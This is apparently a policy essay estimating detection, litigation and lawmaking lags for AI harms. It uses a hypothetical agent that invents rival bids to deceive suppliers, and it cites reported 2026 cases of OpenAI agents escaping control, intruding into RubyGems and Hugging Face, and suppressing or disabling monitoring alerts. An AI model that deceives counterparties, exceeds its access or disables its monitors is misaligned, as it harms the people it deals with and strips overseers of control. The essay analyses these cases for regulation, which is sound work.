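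OpenAI's record fits this incentive but doesn't prove the motive. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring and that officials who knew about it chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. It acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had made them public. The regular disclosure policy it has since adopted should shorten future lags, but OpenAI's own staff still decide which cases to investigate.

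California alleges in a complaint filed in November that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that this is more incidents than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has worked constructively with the state.

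Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports 28 such events in OpenAI's public log. If the two counts covered the same kind of event, the public would have heard about only a third of the losses of control that OpenAI knew of. But the counts may not be comparable. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the larger figure counts cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

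### A range for Ostrand

For Ostrand, the detection lag runs from the first false bid until a supplier or regulator learns about it. In the short case, an employee reports the agent after one year, about the median for occupational fraud. In the long case, the false bids stay hidden for seven years, as a typical cartel does. The middle case of three years is a judgment rather than a measured average, but it fits the earlier assumption that some suppliers become suspicious in year three. All three lags are longer than most in the 2026 agent incidents, because no Ostrand employee is looking for false bids and the suppliers have no logs to search.

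The table shows how much Ostrand will have gained by then. It assumes, as before, that the unbounded agent earns an extra $1 billion in each of the first two years and $0.5 billion a year after that, and that the money earns 15 percent a year.

| Case | Detection lag | Gains with returns by discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 year | $1.2 billion |
| Middle | 3 years | $3.4 billion |
| Long | 7 years | $8.8 billion |

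These lags apply only if somebody outside Ostrand eventually finds out. The 30 percent chance of paying a fine already allows for the possibility that nobody does, so a regulator should not reduce it again for the same reason. But 30 percent may be too high in the long case, since claims become harder to bring as the years pass.

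## Estimating how long a lawsuit takes and what it recovers

The litigation lag begins when a supplier or regulator learns of the false bids. Until it ends, the money Ostrand has already made earns 15 percent a year, and the agent keeps adding to it unless somebody makes the company stop.

### From investigation to payment

A government case usually begins with an investigation, in which officials can send the company subpoenas (binding demands for documents and answers). This stage can take years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, began investigating Amazon in 2019 and sued in 2023. Private plaintiffs generally can't demand documents until they sue, so they may file sooner but with less information.

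After the complaint, the defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that its conduct would be legal even if every allegation were true. In the FTC's case against Amazon, the judge rejected most of the company's arguments a year after the FTC sued. *The New York Times* waited 15 months for a similar ruling in its copyright suit against OpenAI. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, which is often the longest stage. Then they settle or go to trial, and the loser can appeal.

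The federal courts publish median durations for each route. In recent years, the median civil case has ended less than a year after filing, because most suits settle or fail early. The few cases that went to trial typically took about three years to get there, and an appeal typically added nine or ten months. A regulator planning a lawsuit over billions should use the trial figure and probably add to it, since that figure includes many small disputes.

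California's state courts aim to finish three-quarters of large civil cases within a year and all of them within two, but often miss those targets. State law gives plaintiffs five years to bring a case to trial, with some exceptions.

A defendant can profit from delay after it has lost. Federal courts add interest to an unpaid judgment at the yield on one-year Treasury securities. If that yield is 4 percent and Ostrand earns 15 percent on the money it keeps, it gains about $550 million for each year it spends appealing a $5 billion judgment, minus the cost of the appeal bond.

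### Five cases

Two of the cases below concern software that set prices to maximize profit, as Ostrand's agent does. According to the FTC, Amazon's Project Nessie predicted which products other stores would reprice to match Amazon, raised Amazon's prices on those products, and kept them high once the other stores had followed. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department accused the company of basing the recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords.

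The other three cases concern pirated books (*Bartz*), newspaper articles that OpenAI used to train its models (*New York Times*), and contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers.

| Case | Conduct began | Came to light | Suit filed | First binding order | Money paid | Defendant's size, earlier and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC v. Amazon (Nessie) | By 2015 | FTC inquiry from 2019 | September 2023 | None before trial, due in February 2027 | None | Sales of $107 billion in 2015 and $638 billion in 2024 |
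| United States v. RealPage | By 2016, according to tenants | Press report, October 2022 | August 2024 | Proposed settlement, November 2025 | None to the government; landlords agreed to pay tenants over $141 million | Sales of $568 million in 2016; sale price of $10.2 billion in 2021 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | 2021 | By 2024 | August 2024 | Preliminary approval of settlement, September 2025 | $1.5 billion, in installments | New start-up in 2021; worth $183 billion in September 2025 |
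| New York Times v. OpenAI | By 2019, according to the newspaper | By April 2023 | December 2023 | Order to preserve chat records, May 2025 | None by July 2026 | Worth about $17 billion in 2022 and $1.25 trillion in November 2026 |
| United States v. Google (search) | By 2005 | FTC inquiry from 2011 | October 2020 | Ruling on remedies, September 2025 | None | Sales of $6 billion in 2005 and $350 billion in 2024 |

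*Bartz* took 13 months from filing to the first binding order, and the Google case took almost five years. The Google judge ruled in August 2024 that the company had broken the law, but needed another year to decide the remedy. Google appealed in January 2026. These are prominent cases against large companies, so they are a poor guide to how long an ordinary supplier's suit would take.

The Amazon case is the closest to Ostrand's, even in the amount at stake. The FTC estimates that Nessie made Amazon more than $1 billion. Amazon replies that Nessie didn't work as intended and that the company scrapped it years ago. Both sides agree that Nessie was off well before the suit. By the trial date, the last of its profits will be at least seven years old. At 15 percent a year, $1 billion grows to about $2.7 billion in seven years.

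The FTC may not be able to recover much of this money. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency can't win refunds or disgorgement under the law it normally uses to take companies straight to court. The states that joined the suit have their own laws, but the suit's main aim is an order that changes Amazon's conduct.

### What Anthropic paid

Anthropic downloaded more than 7 million pirated books in 2021 and 2022. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. A trial on damages was due that December. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* puts potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled within about two months of the ruling.

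Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement pays about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). Authors and publishers had claimed 91 percent of the books by July 20, 2026, when a judge gave final approval, but their lawyers still had to distribute the money. Anthropic's last installment isn't due until September 2027, three years after the suit began. Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) reports that about 350 authors opted out in the hope of winning more on their own.

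Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was almost four times its revenue in 2024, the year the authors sued, and a penalty that large could have bankrupted it then. When the company settled, the sum was 0.8 percent of its valuation and easy to pay. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic was taking in that much every 17 days.

Whether the settlement deters piracy depends on how it compares with what Anthropic gained by pirating the books. If Anthropic only avoided buying 7 million books at, say, $30 each, it saved $210 million and paid back seven times as much. With a 30 percent chance of having to pay, anything above 3.3 times the gain is enough to deter, so the settlement would be more than enough. But piracy also saved time. If having the books early accounted for even 5 percent of the $183 billion valuation, the gain was about $9 billion and Anthropic repaid only about a sixth of it. Nobody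 has published an estimate of what the time was worth, so we can't tell from the settlement whether piracy was profitable.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California moved much faster against OpenAI than the FTC did against Amazon. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He served a subpoena at the end of September and sued on November 16, four months after the attack. No other state had yet sued over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

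California is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court, and may add up to 100 more defendants. The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight, but removed safeguards from experimental models and ran them in a flawed environment. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, and that its agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

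OpenAI's later disclosures gave the state more material. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says Bonta points to OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value.

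California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, return money it acquired unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties. IBTimes UK reports that the penalty is $2,500 per defendant for each violation the state proves. The order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

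OpenAI objected that the state had singled it out, and pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and framework for identifying misaligned behavior. The state has not yet proven any of its allegations in court.

The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Because it sued quickly, with only this material, it lacked a full list of incidents and will probably spend a long time obtaining the missing documents through the court. California's suit against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, brought under the same competition law, suggests how long the rest of the case could take. The state sued in May 2016, won at trial in January 2020 and defeated the last appeal in February 2023.

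Disgorgement may also recover little. California would have to show how much profit OpenAI made by testing its models unsafely, but the company is losing money overall. Its real gain may have been faster research, which a court would find very hard to value.

### Counting violations

With a penalty of $2,500 per violation, the total depends on what counts as one violation. The table multiplies $2,500 by three possible violation counts for the two named defendants. The million users are hypothetical.

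| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each user OpenAI misled about safety | 1 million | $5 billion |

OpenAI could pay the first sum out of a few minutes' revenue, but the third would exceed the largest settlement in the table of cases. California's claim about misleading statements affects the size of the penalty more than its claims about the attack do, because a false statement can reach millions of people.

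In the Johnson & Johnson case, the judge counted about 275,000 violations, most of them brochures and other marketing materials, and set the penalty at $1,250 each, half the maximum, for a total of $344 million. An appeals court cut this to $302 million because the state hadn't shown what sales representatives told doctors in person. The reduced penalty was less than half a percent of the company's annual sales, even though the court had counted violations generously. Judges can also consider a defendant's wealth when they set the amount per violation, which may raise the penalty for a company that has grown during the case.

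Florida can ask for four times as much per violation. It sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026 over what ChatGPT tells its users, not over agents that break into computers. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and made children dependent on it. The suit has ten counts, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks damages, disgorgement, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

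OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains that the $10,000 penalty applies only to willful violations, which include cases where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Florida's attorney general has threatened penalties in the billions, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. To collect $1 billion, he would need to prove at least 100,000 willful violations. Florida has millions of ChatGPT users, so he could reach that number if the court counts each person OpenAI deceived, but not if it counts each death or injury.

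Florida is also suing Sam Altman personally. It alleges that he directed the company's safety policies, chose which features to release, and profited from those decisions. California named no executives. Altman couldn't escape personal liability by resigning, but Florida must prove that he personally took part in the conduct, and OpenAI may be able to cover some of anything he owes.

### Orders to change conduct

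An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can cost a company more than a fine. OpenAI's revenue is about $10 billion a quarter. If California's order slowed the company's work enough to cut that revenue by 1 percent, it would lose $100 million a quarter, 250 times the $400,000 penalty in the table.

This depends on what the order requires. In the Google case, the government asked the judge to make the company sell its Chrome browser. He refused, but he banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine and required the company to share some search data with rivals. Stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose about 9 percent the next day. Investors clearly thought the order was manageable for Google.

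RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department restricts the use of recent confidential data from competing landlords, the practice that made the software suspect, but includes no fine or admission of wrongdoing. The equivalent for Ostrand would be an order to restore the bounds on its agent. That would end the extra profit but let Ostrand keep what it had already made.

An order against one company may also help its competitors. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (November 2026) named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. If the plaintiffs won the same order against all five, a company that became more careful would have less reason to fear losing business to the other four.

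### Reactions before the judgment

If companies anticipate legal penalties, as defenders of the hopeful view argue, the time to a final order overstates how long the law takes to affect their behavior. There is good evidence that some do. For legal reasons, Anthropic became less willing to train on pirated books. In 2024, before the authors sued, it began buying and scanning millions of printed books, though it kept the pirated copies. It also settled rather than face a trial that could have ruined it.

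OpenAI also reacted quickly to a lawsuit. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month, sooner than a judgment was likely to have changed the product. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta was encouraged by the company's steps.

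But the change evidently didn't satisfy other states. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them filed separate, coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026. Many of the allegations echoed claims that Meta had settled in August, and Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the Meta settlement may have made the states more willing to bring such cases. A defendant therefore has to consider whether settling will attract more suits, which gives it a reason to keep fighting.

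Insurance could impose costs on a company long before a judgment, through higher premiums or stricter conditions. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged coverage of up to $300 million for AI risks, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims because insurers wouldn't cover them fully. Insurers evidently took the risk seriously, but when they refuse to cover a risk, they lose their influence over how the company manages it, and the company can carry on if its investors are willing to pay.

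Most of these reactions came after the conduct had begun, so they are better evidence that lawsuits shorten misconduct than that lawsuits prevent it. Many companies may have avoided such conduct because they feared a suit, but they were never sued, so they don't appear in tables like the one above.

### A range for Ostrand

In the short case, Ostrand settles two years after a supplier learns of the false bids, much as Anthropic settled with the authors who sued it. The middle case allows one year for an investigation, three to reach judgment and one for an appeal. In the long case, the litigation lag is eight years, which is plausible for a determined defendant, since the Justice Department began investigating Google in 2019 and the company was still appealing in 2026.

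The table adds these lags to the detection lags of one, three and seven years, using the same yearly profits and 15 percent return as before. Ostrand may restore the bounds as soon as somebody discovers the false bids, or run the agent until the court order.

| Case | Years from first false bid to order | Gains with returns if the agent stops at discovery | Gains with returns if it runs until the order |
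|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | $1.5 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Middle | 8 | $6.9 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Long | 15 | $27 billion | $35 billion |

How much of this gain a court would recover depends on what the suppliers can prove. Suppose the agent stops at discovery in the middle case, and the court finds that half of Ostrand's $2.5 billion in extra profit before returns came from false bids. The suppliers can then prove losses of $1.25 billion. An award of only that sum would recover 18 percent of the $6.9 billion gain, while disgorgement of the dishonest half with all its returns would recover 50 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance that Ostrand has to pay, the expected recovery is between about 5 and 15 percent of the gain.

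To make the conduct unprofitable on average, the award would have to be about $23 billion, or 18 times the suppliers' proven losses. Punitive damages, which courts can add for especially bad conduct, probably couldn't raise the award that far. The Supreme Court has said they should seldom exceed nine times the actual losses, and at that limit Ostrand's total would be $12.5 billion.

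## Estimating how long new law takes to bind

In the middle case, a court order reaches Ostrand eight years after the first false bid and recovers only part of what the company made. Legislators could also act, for example by requiring every wholesaler to keep limits on its pricing agents. The lawmaking lag includes the time to propose a bill, pass it, let companies prepare and start enforcing it.

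### From proposal to enforcement

The EU AI Act, the broadest AI law so far, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, and for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

| Rule | Starting point | Enacted | Applies from | Time from start |
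|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
| EU duties for high-risk systems built into products | Proposal, April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028 | 7 years 4 months |
| EU power to fine developers of general-purpose models | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | June 2024 | August 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
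| EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent | Grok update, December 2025 | July 2026 | December 2026 | 11 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |

The state laws look faster partly because their timelines start when a bill is introduced. California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took almost two years to get a binding law. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but the audits it requires don't begin until 2028.

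A law's date of application can also change after it passes. The AI Act's high-risk duties were due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for products, according to SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. The official reasons, given in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, are that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up authorities. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) objects that people will wait longer for important safeguards. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, then delayed it until at least June 2026.

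A table of enacted laws also leaves out the bills that failed. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 passed. A regulator therefore can't assume that every recognized problem leads to a law. Several bills may address the same problem, however, so the failure rate of bills doesn't measure how many problems go unregulated.

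The EU took its first enforcement step soon after its powers over general-purpose models began. The European Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 27 days after the powers began. On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their agents' escapes. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first actions are always requests for information.

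As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine under any of the rules in the table. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November open letter urging the EU to move from asking questions to running evaluations, imposing fines and removing models from the market. For a company with OpenAI's revenue, the maximum fine would be 3 percent of annual sales, or about 11 days' worth.

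### When the new law misses the next problem

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it probably didn't require a report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that under SB 53 a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers catastrophic harm, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A state executive order has since asked officials to recommend a broader definition, so California's lawmaking lag has started again for this kind of incident.

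The EU has a similar gap. LawAI points out that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but that "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but not about its agents' intrusion into RubyGems two months earlier. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the act covers such incidents at all.

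The EU's high-risk duties would probably not apply to Ostrand either, even if it did all its business there. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists high-risk areas including hiring, credit and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not negotiations between a wholesaler and its suppliers. Legislators who wanted to regulate Ostrand's agent would need a new law.

### Gains made before the rule applies

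Even a strict law usually lets a company keep what it earned before the law applied. If legislators ban unbounded pricing agents from year seven, Ostrand has to change its agent that year but owes nothing under the ban for years one to six.

This follows from the principle of fairness that people should be able to know the law before they act. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a new civil law normally doesn't impose liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offense.

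Legislators often go further and exempt products already on sale. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new duties apply has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that selling a single unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch before then. Developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 got two extra years to comply, until August 2027, according to the text of the act reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX.

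These exemptions may matter less for AI than for other products, because companies often redesign AI systems, and a high-risk system loses its exemption after a significant redesign. The act's bans also apply to existing systems. But a company that has to change or withdraw its system still keeps the gains it has already made.

Legislatures can pass retroactive laws. The US Superfund law of 1980 made companies pay to clean up waste they had dumped before it passed, and in 1997 Britain imposed a one-off tax of about £5 billion on privatized utilities whose profits it considered excessive. Such laws are rare enough that Ostrand's managers could reasonably ignore the possibility.

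The principle also doesn't protect profits from conduct that was already illegal. The suppliers can sue over the invented bids under existing fraud law, whatever legislators do later. The principle protects only the profits Ostrand made lawfully with an unbounded agent, for example when the agent used Ostrand's size to force a weak supplier to accept a ruinous price.

### The Grok case

The best evidence that governments can act quickly is California's response to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, and within days people were using it to make sexual images of real women and girls without their consent. California's attorney general opened an investigation in mid-January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16. The company had five days to confirm what it was doing to stop the images, according to the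 California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

The cease-and-desist letter was only a demand and imposed no penalty, but other authorities were also acting. The Commission opened a formal investigation under its law on online platforms and ordered X, the social network that carries Grok, to keep its internal documents. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists formal investigations by two British regulators and an Irish one, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok completely. Under this pressure, xAI restricted the feature, although researchers found that users could still get around the restrictions.

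The EU then banned AI systems that make such images, including those without reasonable safeguards against making them. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

There is good evidence that the scandal caused the ban. The Commission's November 2025 draft of the Digital Omnibus didn't include one. In mid-January, while Grok was in the news, the European Parliament announced that it would seek a ban, according to Eunews (2026). In March, the Commission confirmed that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems that could make the images, even though it had called the images clearly illegal. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) treats the ban as a direct result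 of the scandal.

Other causes probably helped. The amending law gives the spread of "nudification" apps as a reason for the ban and doesn't mention Grok. Even after the scandal, Parliament's lead negotiators left the ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. The ban's supporters were also lucky that a suitable bill was already under way. The EU had to pass the Digital Omnibus before August 2, 2026, or the high-risk duties would have started on their original date. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia could therefore threaten to block the bill unless it included the ban. Parliament passed it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The law probably wouldn't have contained the ban without the scandal, and a ban would probably have taken much longer if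 supporters hadn't been able to add it to this bill.

California moved fastest because it didn't need a new law. Its letter cited existing statutes on sexual images and child abuse material, and the Unfair Competition Law it later used against OpenAI. Enforcing existing law can still be slow. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* reports that Italy's data protection authority began investigating the chatbot company Character.AI in November 2024 and fined it in July 2026.

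Grok's victims were also easy to find, because the images circulated in public. Eunews cites a campaign group's estimate that Grok had made 3 million sexually explicit images, and hardly any politician wanted to defend them. Ostrand's suppliers, by contrast, don't know that its agent lied to them. A law that restricted pricing agents would also divide politicians, because shops benefit from Ostrand's low prices.

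### How a deployer can lengthen the lag

A company can use the time before a law passes to make the law less likely. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such a company starts operating where the law is unclear, or where its business is illegal but officials are slow to enforce the law. It then tries to grow "too big to ban", so that its customers will protest if politicians try to stop it.

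Uber is their best-known example. In 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to limit the growth of ride-hailing. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed customers long waits and encouraged them to write to the city. The city dropped the plan. New York froze new licenses in 2018, but by then it had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles, up from about 63,000 in 2015. The freeze let the existing vehicles stay on the road.

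Uber also showed that a company can appeal to a higher level of government. In 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, rejected a ballot measure that Uber and its rival Lyft had backed, so the city kept requiring fingerprint checks for drivers. Both companies left and returned a year later, after Texas passed a law that overrode the city's rules.

AI companies have tried something similar with federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although such an order can't repeal them.

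Some in the industry have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

The spending may have limited effect or even backfire. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarizes.

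It is also hard to tell how much lobbying contributes to any delay. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years, and the EU later postponed part of it. But the standards were late, which could have justified a delay even without lobbying. Legislators rejected a Commission proposal to make the new dates depend on when standards and other tools were ready, and set fixed dates instead. The proposal could have rewarded companies for slowing that work down.

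Ostrand would find it difficult to use Uber's strategy. Uber's customers knew what they were defending, but Ostrand would struggle to campaign openly for the right to invent rival bids. It could still join a broader campaign against limits on AI agents, and its shops might help.

### Companies that support the rules

Large AI developers have also supported regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards. OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and has called for common global standards for reporting incidents.

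This support can be sincere and still serve a company's interests. If a developer already spends money on safety, it benefits from a law that makes its rivals do the same. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones, and a mild law may remove the pressure for a stricter one. SB 53 is much milder than the bill California's governor vetoed. Whatever their motives, developers that support a law have less reason to delay it.

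Companies may also change before they have to. Developers could sign the EU's code in 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone, and those that did began organizing their safety work around the coming rules. But early compliance was far from complete. Developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish summaries of their training data since August 2025. Mondaq reports that a year later, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries. Some may have been relying on the extra time allowed for older models, so fewer may have been in breach.

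### A range for Ostrand

In the short case, legislators take one year, about as long as they took with the EU's ban on sexual images or SB 53. The middle case is four years, slightly longer than the time from ChatGPT's release to the start of the EU's power to fine developers of models like the one behind ChatGPT. The long case is seven years, as with the EU's high-risk duties.

The table adds these lags to the detection lags of one, three and seven years. It assumes that legislators recognize the problem as soon as a supplier does, which is optimistic, and that Ostrand runs its unbounded agent until the new rule applies. Yearly profits and returns are the same as before.

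| Case | Lawmaking lag | Years from first false bid to binding rule | Gains with returns by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 year | 2 | $2.5 billion |
| Middle | 4 years | 7 | $8.8 billion |
| Long | 7 years | 14 | $30 billion |

The new rule doesn't take back these gains, but it stops the agent from earning another $0.5 billion a year, so Ostrand would pay to postpone it. A $100 million campaign would be worth the money if it raised the chance of a one-year delay by more than 20 percentage points. If several wholesalers had removed their bounds and shared the cost, a smaller increase would be enough.

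If legislators pass a rule at all, it would take effect in each case a year before the date estimated earlier for the court order. The rule would help Ostrand's restrained rivals more than the order would, because it would bind the whole trade.

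## Judging when a penalty comes too late

Ostrand might face a final court order 3, 8 or 15 years after its agent's first false bid, and a new law about a year sooner in each case. Whether that is too late depends on what Ostrand can do in the meantime. A response is timely if

detection lag + legal lag + time to comply < time available

The legal lag is the litigation lag or the lawmaking lag, depending on whether the response is a lawsuit or a new law. The time available for that response is how long the deployer needs to reach a position that the penalty can't affect.

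When a penalty becomes too late depends on its purpose. It is too late to deter Ostrand once the gain exceeds the expected penalty, to save a supplier that has closed, or to bind a company that the courts can no longer reach.

The time to comply is usually short for software. Ostrand can restore the bounds on its agent within days. But a developer that has published a model's trained parameters can't recall the copies, however quickly a court acts.

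### The nuclear precedent

The test comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) based its goals for detecting a diversion on how long a country would need to turn the material into weapon parts. An advisory group proposed the figures in 1977 (Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The table gives the goals from the 2001 edition of the agency's glossary.

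| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA could accept longer detection times in countries where it had concluded there was no hidden nuclear activity. The 2022 edition of its glossary keeps the conversion times and defines detection time as an estimate of the time available for detection.

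Cochran found the conversion times for metal reasonable. He estimated that in 1945 American scientists made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. The one-month goal puzzled him, because a country could finish its weapon parts weeks before the inspectors had to notice. He also thought even a month was too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the country. The timeliness test therefore has to include the legal lag and the time to comply as well as the detection lag.

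Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, report that specialists disagreed about how to define timeliness and whether to spend effort on detecting diversions of nuclear material faster or on detecting smaller ones. A regulator of AI agents has the same choice between frequent, shallow checks and rare, thorough ones.

The comparison with nuclear material fails in several ways. The IAEA can state the dangerous amount (8 kilograms for plutonium, for example), and engineers know roughly how long the remaining work takes, whereas nobody knows how much money, data or research lead would put a company beyond the law, or how long it would take to get there. The agency also assumes that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs for a bomb. That caution is sensible for nuclear weapons, but a regulator who assumed the same of every company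 would treat each of them as days from being beyond the law.

Inspectors can also count and measure nuclear material, while nobody routinely checks Ostrand's negotiations. Diverted plutonium normally harms nobody until someone builds a weapon, so timely detection can prevent nearly all the harm, but Ostrand's suppliers start losing money with the first false bid.

### A race with a prize at the end

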